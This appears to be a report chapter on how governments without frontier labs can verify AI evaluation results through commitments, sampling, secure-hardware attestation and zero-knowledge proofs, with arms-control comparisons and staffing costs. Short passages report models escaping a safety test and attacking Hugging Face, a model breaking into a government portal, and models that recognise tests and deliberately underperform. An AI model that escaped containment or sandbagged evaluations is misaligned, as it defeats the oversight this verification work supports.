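The simplest tool is a commitment, which lets an evaluator publish a fingerprint of a model or test record while keeping the file itself secret. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the evaluator later shows someone the file, that person can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

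For 1,000 transcripts, the evaluator adds a long random number to each and hashes the result to get a fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from guessing a short transcript and checking the guess against its fingerprint. The evaluator then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the resulting fingerprints until only one is left, which it publishes. To reveal one transcript later, it hands over the transcript, its random number and ten other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the published fingerprint. The other 999 transcripts stay secret.

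*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a running model using a commitment. The computer running the model commits to every intermediate value in its calculation. A checker picks one output value at random and recomputes it from the values that fed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the process until it reaches the input. In a test on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof.

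In the experiments, a model that behaved very differently from the promised one never passed. The method gives less assurance that the right model hasn't been slightly changed. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer that keeps its model secret might not accept.

### Re-scoring 60 transcripts out of 1,000

Suppose an evaluator commits to 1,000 scored transcripts, and a foreign government then has 60 of them drawn at random and re-scored. If 50 of the 1,000 scores are wrong, the first transcript drawn has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being a correctly scored one. If it is, the second has a chance of 949 in 999, and so on. The chance that all 60 are correctly scored is

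(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 0.042,

so the government has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If only 10 scores are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (931/941) ≈ 0.537,

and the chance of finding one falls to about 46%. To raise it to 95%, the government would need to have about 260 transcripts re-scored.

Whether a 46% chance is good enough depends on the claim. If a model succeeds on 83% of 1,000 tasks, ten wrong scores can move that rate by at most one percentage point. Chance alone gives a margin of about 2.3 points, so the errors would hardly matter. But if the evaluator claims that the model never broke into the network, a single wrong score would make the claim false, and 60 draws would have only a 6% chance of finding it. Re-scoring every attempt that came close to succeeding would be better for a claim like that.

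A clean sample also can't show that the 1,000 transcripts are the right ones. The evaluator could have made 1,500 attempts and committed to the 1,000 it liked best, used a different model, or written some of the transcripts itself.

The evaluator must commit before anyone knows which transcripts will be drawn. Neither side should control the draw, which could use the numbers from a public lottery held afterwards. If the evaluator could withhold transcripts as too sensitive, it could withhold the ones it scored wrongly, so a refusal to open a transcript should count as an error. Both sides also need to agree on scoring rules in advance, because honest graders often disagree about what an agent did. If government staff may not read the transcripts, an institute that both sides trust could do the re-scoring.

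### Secure hardware that signs the result

Attestation makes it much harder to invent transcripts or test the wrong model. It is a signed statement from secure hardware that a particular program ran on particular inputs, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognize the chip's signature.
2. Someone starts an enclave, a sealed area in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory. The owner of the computer can't read what is inside.
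3. The hardware takes the fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. It signs the list of fingerprints together with a fresh random number from the person checking, so that nobody can present an old list as a new one.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the list with the fingerprints of software they have inspected. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
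5. The software runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement containing the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program, along with the result.

A foreign government could receive the statement from step 5, a small file that contains neither the model nor the questions. An analyst could check its signature on a laptop.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of their design and ran three benchmarks on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. The design also lets a customer confirm later that the model answering a question is the one that was tested. That would help the supervisor in Maputo, who needs to know which version a bank is getting.

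The prototype was expensive because it used Amazon enclaves without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The team also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An accurate attestation of the compressed model's score would have been misleading about the original.

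Newer chips remove most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia GPU with built-in protection. The test took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 minutes without. Both runs were inside secure hardware, so the comparison excludes any time the hardware itself adds.

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly if engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1–3% across four or eight GPUs, though a poor setup could slow it by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test security. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described the lack of multi-GPU support as the technology's central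 limitation.

The trial that matters most to non-frontier states took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google's proprietary Gemini models without seeing the model and without Google seeing their questions. Singapore's AI institute used its own secret prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. An earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AISI had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

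*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and its weak points. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single GPU. Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so nobody outside the company could inspect everything in the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

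Enclaves are usually trusted because cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested, so the evaluators had to trust it more than the design intends. The team published no scores or running costs, but it cites an earlier estimate of less than 5% extra computing. It found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

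Even so, Singapore kept its questions secret from a developer whose model it could not have tested on its own authority. Mozambique could do the same with questions about banking in Portuguese, if a developer agreed, and could reuse them on the next model without worrying that the developer had trained on them.

These checks all depend on the secret inside the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which is a large assumption when the computer belongs to a government with something to hide. The major suppliers of such chips are also American. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that recipients can choose which maker to trust. But the developer would then have to put its model on all of these systems, and a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

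### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, it could show that the model with a certain fingerprint answered 83 of 100 questions correctly. The recipient doesn't have to trust the computer that ran the model, because the evidence is mathematical.

The developer first commits to the model. It then writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers, which all hold only if the developer did every step correctly. It also commits to the intermediate values, and the checker then tests the equations at random points that the developer could not have predicted. Random numbers mixed into the answers hide the real values.

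A few random points are enough because the method packs the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is one million and the checker chooses among 2⁶⁴ points, the chance that a false claim survives one check is at most

10⁶/2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about one in 18 trillion. The developer can also let a hash of its commitments choose the points, which gives it no practical way to pick convenient ones. It can then produce the proof alone and send it to any government that wants to check it.

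South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to benchmark results for models with secret weights. Checking such a proof is quick, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give these costs for larger models:

| System | What it proves | Model size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
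| zkLLM | That the model processed a 2,048-token text correctly | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | How well the model does on inputs an auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, counting only the operations it covers |
| Attestable | That the model's output is correct | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens, according to the vendor |

The second is closest to what a supervisor would want, and the check takes less than half a second. These systems could already handle a short test of a small model. But AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. One GPU would need about 15 months to prove a calculation that long at zkLLM's speed, or about 22 days at the vendor's. A developer could divide the work among many GPUs, but frontier models are probably much larger than the models used to measure these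 speeds. A proof of the model's calculation also wouldn't cover the simulated network.

The time these checks take is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for a 32-billion-parameter model that is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of the speedup comes from a better GPU, and the system doesn't yet hide the model.

Another difficulty is that most of these systems prove a simplified, whole-number version of the model, and rounding can make it answer differently from the version customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random samples of the calculation that actually ran. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, although Song has not yet shown that the timed version keeps everything hidden. With the default settings, a company could do just under half of the calculation wrongly and still pass. The check would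 catch a company that used a cheaper model for a whole answer, but not one that carefully mixed two models. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much work.

For a frontier model in 2026, attestation is therefore more practical than zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs would be worth the extra computation when two governments do not trust each other's chips and the test is short.

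### Britain, Norway and the closed box

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem. A state without nuclear weapons may want to confirm that a nuclear power has dismantled a warhead, but the warhead's design is secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping such a state build one. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors could confirm the dismantlement without learning the design. The Norwegian participants included NORSAR, which later examined the Lop Nur signals.

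Radioactive material gives off gamma rays, and a full measurement of them could reveal how a warhead is built. The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and simple electronics. The box compares the measurement with a standard that both sides have agreed on and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

They tried out the method in Norway in June 2009 and swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power, which they called Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the material in the warhead. The inspectors used seals and tags to track the containers during the mock dismantlement, and used the box to check what was inside. The exercise put no real warhead secrets at risk, and each side learned what worried the other.

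The hardest problem was getting both sides to trust the box. The host worries that the box stores more information than its lamp shows, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green every time. Once the box has been near a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the inspectors take it away and open it. Britain and Norway designed the box together and kept it simple enough for both to understand how it worked.

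Random choice can also help here. Suppose the host supplies ten identical-looking boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host does best by rigging five. Even if the inspectors always recognize a rigged box when they open it, the host has about a 28% chance of cheating undetected, because they may use a rigged box and dismantle a good one. If they dismantle five boxes instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 10%.

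An AI chip is much harder to check in this way because it has billions of tiny parts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the comparison of a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

A green lamp also shows only that the object meets the standard, so inspectors would have to follow the object from the missile or storage site to know that it came from a real weapon. Attestation has the same gap, because it identifies the file that went into the enclave but doesn't show whether the developer uses that file anywhere else.

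The British and Norwegian work is good evidence that a state can help design a check on something it isn't allowed to see. It is weaker evidence that the check would work against someone determined to cheat, since the two countries were friendly and used a harmless substitute for a warhead.

### What would other states receive from an AI agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to release their strongest models only after certain tests. Each would want to check on the other, and everyone else would want to know whether they were keeping the agreement. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check, from security features in chips to spying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover much of the same ground and add physical inspections. Both surveys are mainly about how the parties could convince each other. The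 last column below is an inference from what each method produces:

| Method | What the parties get | What another state could probably receive |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Signed results that it can check itself, if it trusts the chip |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Data to compare with the declared use | A signed verdict, but not the data |
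| Power meters and other sensors, with some calculations run again | An estimate of total computing, and a check on declared work | The totals and a verdict, but not the models |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Counts of chips, and evidence that nobody has moved them | The counts, if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Testimony | A summary that protects the witnesses |
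| National intelligence | Secret findings | Whatever the owner decides to share |

Baker and colleagues note that intelligence findings are harder for third parties to verify. Germany had that problem with the American claim about Lop Nur.

A result from an intercepting device would be more useful, because both rivals would have examined the device beforehand. They have opposite reasons to lie, so even a state that never saw the device could have some confidence in a result that both accept. That confidence would be misplaced if the two had secretly agreed to relax a limit.

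Other states could help carry out some of the checks. In one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, servers around the world check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km of the server. Kenya or Brazil could host such a server and see the replies directly, much as countries host monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

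A signed test result also covers only a model that its developer has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task of accounting for known data centres and looking for hidden ones. For example, attestation of OpenAI's public models would not have revealed the internal model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Most of the technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and most of the approaches they describe need years of research. According to Baker and colleagues, the methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but testimony and intelligence are the hardest to pass on to other governments. Physical inspection is more promising for third states. Inspectors could start counting chips now if the host let them in, and the host could share the count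 without revealing anything about its models.

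## What skills and staff does a government need to use the results?

A government office in Maputo could check the signature on a test result with a laptop, but it would still need someone who could explain what the result means for a bank. The number of staff it needs depends on how much of the work it wants to do itself. It could read other people's reports critically, re-score a sample of the answers behind them, run existing tests on the models it can access, or design new tests.

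The table gives rough requirements for each level. The test prices come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform where developers share models. The number of researchers in the last row comes from UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The other staff numbers are estimates for an office that handles a few evaluations a year.

| Level | What the staff do | Staff | Computing and other costs |
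|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Question the evaluator, work out margins of error, advise the decision-maker | 2 or 3 analysts, perhaps part-time (estimate) | Office computers |
| Re-scoring | Grade a random sample of answers again | The same analysts, plus two graders per language who know the subject, for a week or two each time (estimate) | Office computers, and a secure room for sensitive transcripts |
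| Running existing tests | Set up public tests on models they can buy or download | 4 to 6 people, mostly software engineers (estimate) | From 12 cents to about $9,500 per test of one model in April 2026, before any repeats |
| Designing new tests | Decide what to measure, write and check the tasks, draw out the model's full ability | More than 30 technical researchers at Britain's institute in May 2024 | A large computing budget for cyber tests, much less for tests of everyday use |

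### From reading reports to writing tests

A team that reads evaluation results mainly needs practice, some knowledge of statistics and a standard set of questions. Knowing why a test was made also helps. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that tests for guiding a model's development favour speed and detailed diagnosis, while tests of whether a system is ready for use favour caution. If a supplier quotes a development test in a hospital tender, the result may not show whether the system is ready for use in the hospital.

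*Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a September meeting at Daystar University where policymakers and academics heard the main findings of the International AI Safety Report. A meeting like this is a good way to learn what experts think, but a government team reading evaluation results would also have to ask what evidence supports those views.

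Re-scoring is easy when the answers are short. One person spending five minutes on each could grade 60 chatbot answers in five hours. Records of an agent's work can be far longer. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, and even 1% of that would be roughly 750,000 words and take about 50 hours to read. An office would have to trust software to find the important passages.

Computing costs matter once a government runs tests itself. Question-and-answer tests are cheap and can often be shortened with little loss of accuracy. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut one general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent tests are harder to shrink because each task is long and its result depends partly on chance. The best available method reduces them by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A single run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, cost between $7.80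 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it.

Repeating tests raises the cost further. On one customer-service test, performance fell from 60% to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times instead of once, and a bank would care more about the 25%. Testing nine models on nine tests for one public ranking cost about $40,000, so running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Spending more also doesn't make up for a badly designed test. In the original version of the customer-service test's airline section, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

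Designing tests for dangerous abilities is the hardest level to reach. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests that can properly probe models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build, and that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Few non-frontier states could design such tests alone. But a country can design other useful tests without matching Britain's institute. For example, a test of farming advice in Kiswahili needs farmers and agronomists more than it needs a supercomputer.

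### The French advice, applied to a clinic

France's AI institute, INESIA, published advice in 2026 for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to UK AISI, INESIA tells them to start by identifying what decision the work will inform, who it is for, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests, go deeper only if those tests find something worth pursuing, and state the limits of what they did.

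Suppose a health ministry has tried a triage assistant in 20 clinics and must decide whether to extend it to 400. The assistant talks to patients in Kiswahili and advises them whether to go to hospital. The director of clinical services will decide, and would stop the scheme if the assistant missed more than 5% of emergencies.

The ministry's nurses start by writing 30 emergencies in the words patients would use. They add some minor complaints, because an assistant that sent everybody to hospital would pass a test made up only of emergencies. Running the 30 emergencies would cost about $3, much less than the nurses' time. This estimate assumes 1,000 tokens each way for each emergency, at $15 per million tokens in and $75 per million out, which Hugging Face gives as the price of Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model.

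If the assistant misses 6 of the 30, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 10% to 37%. That range is already over the director's limit, so the ministry can stop testing and go back to the supplier.

A perfect score would settle much less. An assistant that missed 9.5% of emergencies would still get all 30 right about one time in twenty, since

0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

To be equally confident that the miss rate was below 5%, the ministry would need 59 emergencies without a miss, or 299 to show it was below 1%. So the nurses would write a larger set of cases only if the assistant did well on the first one. If it also did well on those, the ministry could extend its use to a few more clinics and track how often nurses overrode it.

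*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation is necessary only if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome, a general rule that fits this approach. The paper acknowledges that evaluators have no single measure for comparing how informative two tests are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also considers it an open question whether versions that use less computing power count as good practice. A ministry that uses a shortened test should therefore state that the test was shortened.

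A weakness of this advice is that evaluators who start from a known decision are unlikely to find a danger that nobody has thought of. The health ministry can reasonably leave hacking tests out of its triage decision, but some other office still has to watch for what the same model could do to the hospitals' computers.

### What the free tools provide

UK AISI gives away much of its testing software. Inspect, released in May 2024, lets a tester set up a test, run it on different models and keep a detailed log. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* announced a five-part guide to running tests, containing them safely, managing and auditing calls to model companies, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting the largest open-weight models.

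Using existing testing software such as Inspect could save a small office a lot of work. The evaluation company Apollo dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that Apollo said would have taken it months to build. IDinsight and its partners offer a separate playbook for testing a public service rather than a model.

Containment matters even to a beginner. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test in July 2026, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. A ministry could have a similar accident if it gave a capable agent hacking exercises on its ordinary office network.

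The office would still have to pay for the model's answers and employ engineers to keep the system working. The guide's advice on hosting large models is written for users with a supercomputer. Free software also doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. The 200 tests mostly draw on public benchmarks, so developers may have trained on the questions. A government that wants secret questions about fraud against its own banks has to write them itself.

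### What Kenya, India and their neighbours have built

Kenya is the Network's only African member. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch in San Francisco in November 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes the envoy's office as a diplomatic mission for new technologies. The office has done well in that role. Kenya co-sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, and in December 2025 it won support for another on AI's environmental effects.

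Opoku argues that Kenya is ahead of most African countries because of coordination and measurement, and that the gap "isn't resources". This is a persuasive explanation of how Kenya got into the Network, but it is less persuasive about testing, because membership did not by itself give Kenya the engineers or machines to run the models. Opoku's admiring account names no testing team, staff numbers or testing budget, which fits the record of the joint exercises, in which Kenya wrote tasks and Singapore ran them.

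India has plenty of computing hardware, but the status of its safety institute is less clear. Its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, offers access to more than 38,000 GPUs, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced that the institute would have a central hub, with universities and companies taking on projects. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital-rights group Access Now later told ThePrint that the government had changed the plan to a "virtual institute", and that it was unclear how much it had spent on it. The government magazine New India Samachar (March 2026) described tools and frameworks as still in development.

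The available budget figures cover the whole of India's AI mission. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government cut the 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and budgeted 10 billion for the following year. More than 85% of the computing subsidy went to building Indian models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* reports that funding for governance frameworks remains limited. India could probably run a serious programme of tests on open-weight models with a small share of the mission's GPUs and a permanent team of engineers.

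Southeast Asia's AI safety network was still mostly a plan at the start of 2026. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration founding it on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network's purpose as pooling expertise and guiding policy for the bloc's existing committees. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. The network's greatest asset for actual testing is Singapore's membership in the bloc.

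Africa already has a working regional body, though it mainly does research and teaching. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organization with a team of 13, lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with Canadian and British government funding. The center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes one of the hub's main projects, which works with community organizations to classify and record the harm AI does to women and girls. The center has also published a paper on an African agenda for AI safety. It planned its free online course for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000, so many people are interested. But the course covers law, ethics and governance, and graduates would still have to learn how to run a test or calculate a margin of error.

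The center also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in February 2026 and brought together 15 organizations from Africa, India and Latin America. Its members include Masakhane's hub for African languages, which could be a good partner for a government that needs test questions or graders.

### Tests in a country's own languages

Institutes abroad can translate a test, but they can't easily tell whether its questions sound like ones a local person would ask. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to match a test to the system's place, purpose and audience, and to reflect how real users talk to it. UK AISI reports that a new British test of whether AI systems admit to being AI covers only five languages, in text and speech.

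Grading is as important as translation. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) points out that AI graders often miss context, especially in languages with little text for a model to learn from. Suppose an AI grader passes 85 of 100 Telugu answers and a Telugu speaker would disagree with it on 15, the rate in the Network's multilingual exercise. The speaker would have passed only 70 answers if the AI was too lenient in all 15 cases, and all 100 if it was too strict in all 15. Two Telugu speakers could each grade the whole set in about a day (an estimate, at five minutes an answer) and remove most of that doubt.

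Local tests can also change which model looks best. Construction World reports that some Indian models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. A ministry would want to know who wrote those benchmarks before buying a model. If the Indian models also did better on the ministry's own forms and letters, their world rankings would hardly matter for processing those documents.

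People who speak a country's languages give it something to trade, much as Norway's geology did in the 1960s. Like Norway, the country will gain more if its own people also do the analysis. A government that supplies questions and graders should therefore ask in return for the full logs and for places for its staff on the team that runs the models.

### National and regional teams

Governments in a region could save a lot by running tests together. If ten of them shared a $320,000 programme, each would pay $32,000. They would need one group of engineers instead of ten, and each country could supply graders for its own languages. France has done something similar domestically with INESIA, which brings together existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency, a digital research institute and the national testing laboratory, LNE (2025).

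Interpreting results is harder for governments to share than running tests. A bank supervisor may need an answer this week and may not be free to show a supplier's contract to neighbouring governments. Those governments may also disagree about a model, particularly if one of them is promoting it. A state that left all interpretation to a regional office would depend on whichever neighbour had the best engineers instead of on London or Washington. So each state should keep at least a small team to interpret results, while a regional body runs the tests and trains people.

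States could begin sharing test results before any regional office opens. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests because they publish a single score and withhold the detailed results. It recommends publishing the full records in a common format. If Kenya's graders had already checked a model's Kiswahili answers, Tanzania could re-score a sample of them and spend its money on new questions.

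### Competing with AI companies for staff

Britain's institute recruited people from Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies, according to CEPA. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, credits its success to early political backing, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Bradley has since left to found a start-up in San Francisco, so even a well-funded institute can lose staff. The EU's AI Office struggled to hire, and a poorer government would find it even harder to match company salaries.

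The pay gap matters most when hiring engineers to run tests and researchers to design them. A regional team could pay a few of them competitive salaries, while ten separate ministries could each offer only one ordinary salary. The team could also borrow university researchers for a year at a time, which would suit those who want to keep an academic career.

To read and re-score results, a government can draw on people outside the AI field. Central banks employ statisticians, audit offices employ people who question other people's figures, and a nurse who speaks Kiswahili may be the best judge of an AI triage assistant. AI companies compete less for these people. They could keep their existing jobs and meet regularly to go through new reports, so that the country would not lose all its capacity when one specialist left. Their ordinary work would also keep them in practice between AI evaluations,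 much as analysts who watch for nuclear tests stay in practice by analysing earthquakes.

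## Could a body like the test-ban organization do this for AI?

The CTBTO can send every member the same recordings because hundreds of monitoring stations feed their data to Vienna. A similar body for AI would first have to get its evidence from the companies that build the models.

### Where the comparison fails

Monitoring stations can detect an underground explosion in another country without that country's permission. After the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa, the nearest Russian stations stopped sending data, but stations elsewhere had recorded the blast. Outsiders can't test a closed AI model in this way if its developer refuses access or the developer's government forbids it. A data centre's power use and its owner's chip purchases may show that a company is training a large model, but not whether that model can break into a bank's computer systems. The comparison holds up fairly well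 for open-weight models, because any government can test a downloaded copy.

An explosion also has a single yield. Seismologists may disagree about its size, but their methods don't change it. A model's score does depend on how the tester instructs and equips the model, which is why the British and American teams in the Network's 2024 pilot got such different reading scores from the same one. Staff at a centre for AI would have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities before they had any data to send, so the centre could not simply collect neutral data and leave all the judgement to its members.

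Models can also react to being tested. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that some may recognize tests and deliberately do worse on those for dangerous abilities. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity, but the bomb itself doesn't respond to monitoring.

Weapons inspectors usually know what they are looking for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same group of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would have to decide whether an ability is dangerous, and one government may want to ban an ability that another wants for its own defence.

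Test methods for AI also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. According to the UN panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A treaty that named either test would probably have been out of date before most parliaments ratified it. It would be better for a treaty to state what the tests are for and let technical staff choose and replace them.

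Finally, governments own and run the test ban's stations, so a treaty between governments binds those who hold the evidence. But private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An AI treaty would work only if each state with a frontier developer also passed a law requiring the developer to cooperate. This is possible, since chemical companies already accept international inspectors under such laws. However, the American order of June 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

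### What carries over

The test ban's early history may be a better guide than its treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts had worked for almost eighteen years before negotiations on the treaty began, and participants in its first trials exchanged only short reports. The Network's joint exercises resemble those trials in that they involve a few governments and mostly public tests. Participants have already found differences in method that no single institute would have noticed. The Network could grow in the same way, by admitting more countries and moving to more sensitive material once the members trust the procedure.

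An AI body could also match the CTBTO's equal timing by sending every government the same warning in the same hour, even if it had to withhold other information. The CTBTO has operated for almost thirty years under a treaty that is not in force, so states can evidently run a shared service before they agree on how to deal with countries that cheat.

An AI body could keep part of the test-ban organization's rule against accusing anyone. Its staff could report that a model completed six in ten attacks under stated conditions, and leave governments to decide whether the developer had broken an agreement.

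The test-ban organization's open recordings let outsiders check the American claim about Lop Nur. These are harder to replace, because an AI body can't share transcripts of successful cyberattacks with every government. It would need another way to expose its own mistakes, such as guaranteeing that at least three institutes from different regions may test the same model.

### The bodies that already exist

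The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a technical body. At its December 2025 meeting, it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Some of its members can test closed models, but each does so under its own arrangements with developers. The Network shares its methods widely, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant to help evaluators serving both member and non-member governments, but its public announcements mention no duty to share results.

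Two other bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, summarize evidence that others have produced. Governments announced the Safety Report at a summit in November 2023, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The UN panel began work in 2026. The two are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the lead author of the report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for one of its most relevant findings, that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

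| Body | Members | Access to closed models | Output | Duty to share results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Through each member's own arrangements | Joint exercises and guidance | None announced |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert authors | None of its own | Summaries of published evidence | Publishes its reports |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None of its own | An annual report and shorter briefs | Gives its reports to all UN members at once |
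| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | Up to two days of talks a year and a summary by the chairs | None |
| China's proposed organization | Open to all countries | Unclear in June 2026 | Unclear in June 2026 | Unclear in June 2026 |

The UN panel comes closest to the CTBTO in how it distributes its work. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel makes its assessments available to all member states simultaneously. But the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) tells the panel to analyse existing research and gives it no right to see a model, and the panel has no results from inside closed models to share. Several Network members have had such results, but they are not obliged to share them with anyone.

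The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, which is an awkward limit for cyberattacks. The panel's remit covers a criminal using a model to rob a bank but not an army using the same model against the same bank, even though a government would learn about both from one test.

Annual reports are too slow for a bank supervisor, though they are quick by the standards of science bodies. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over an assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's AI panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, almost three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel may issue shorter briefs in between, though these go through less scientific scrutiny.

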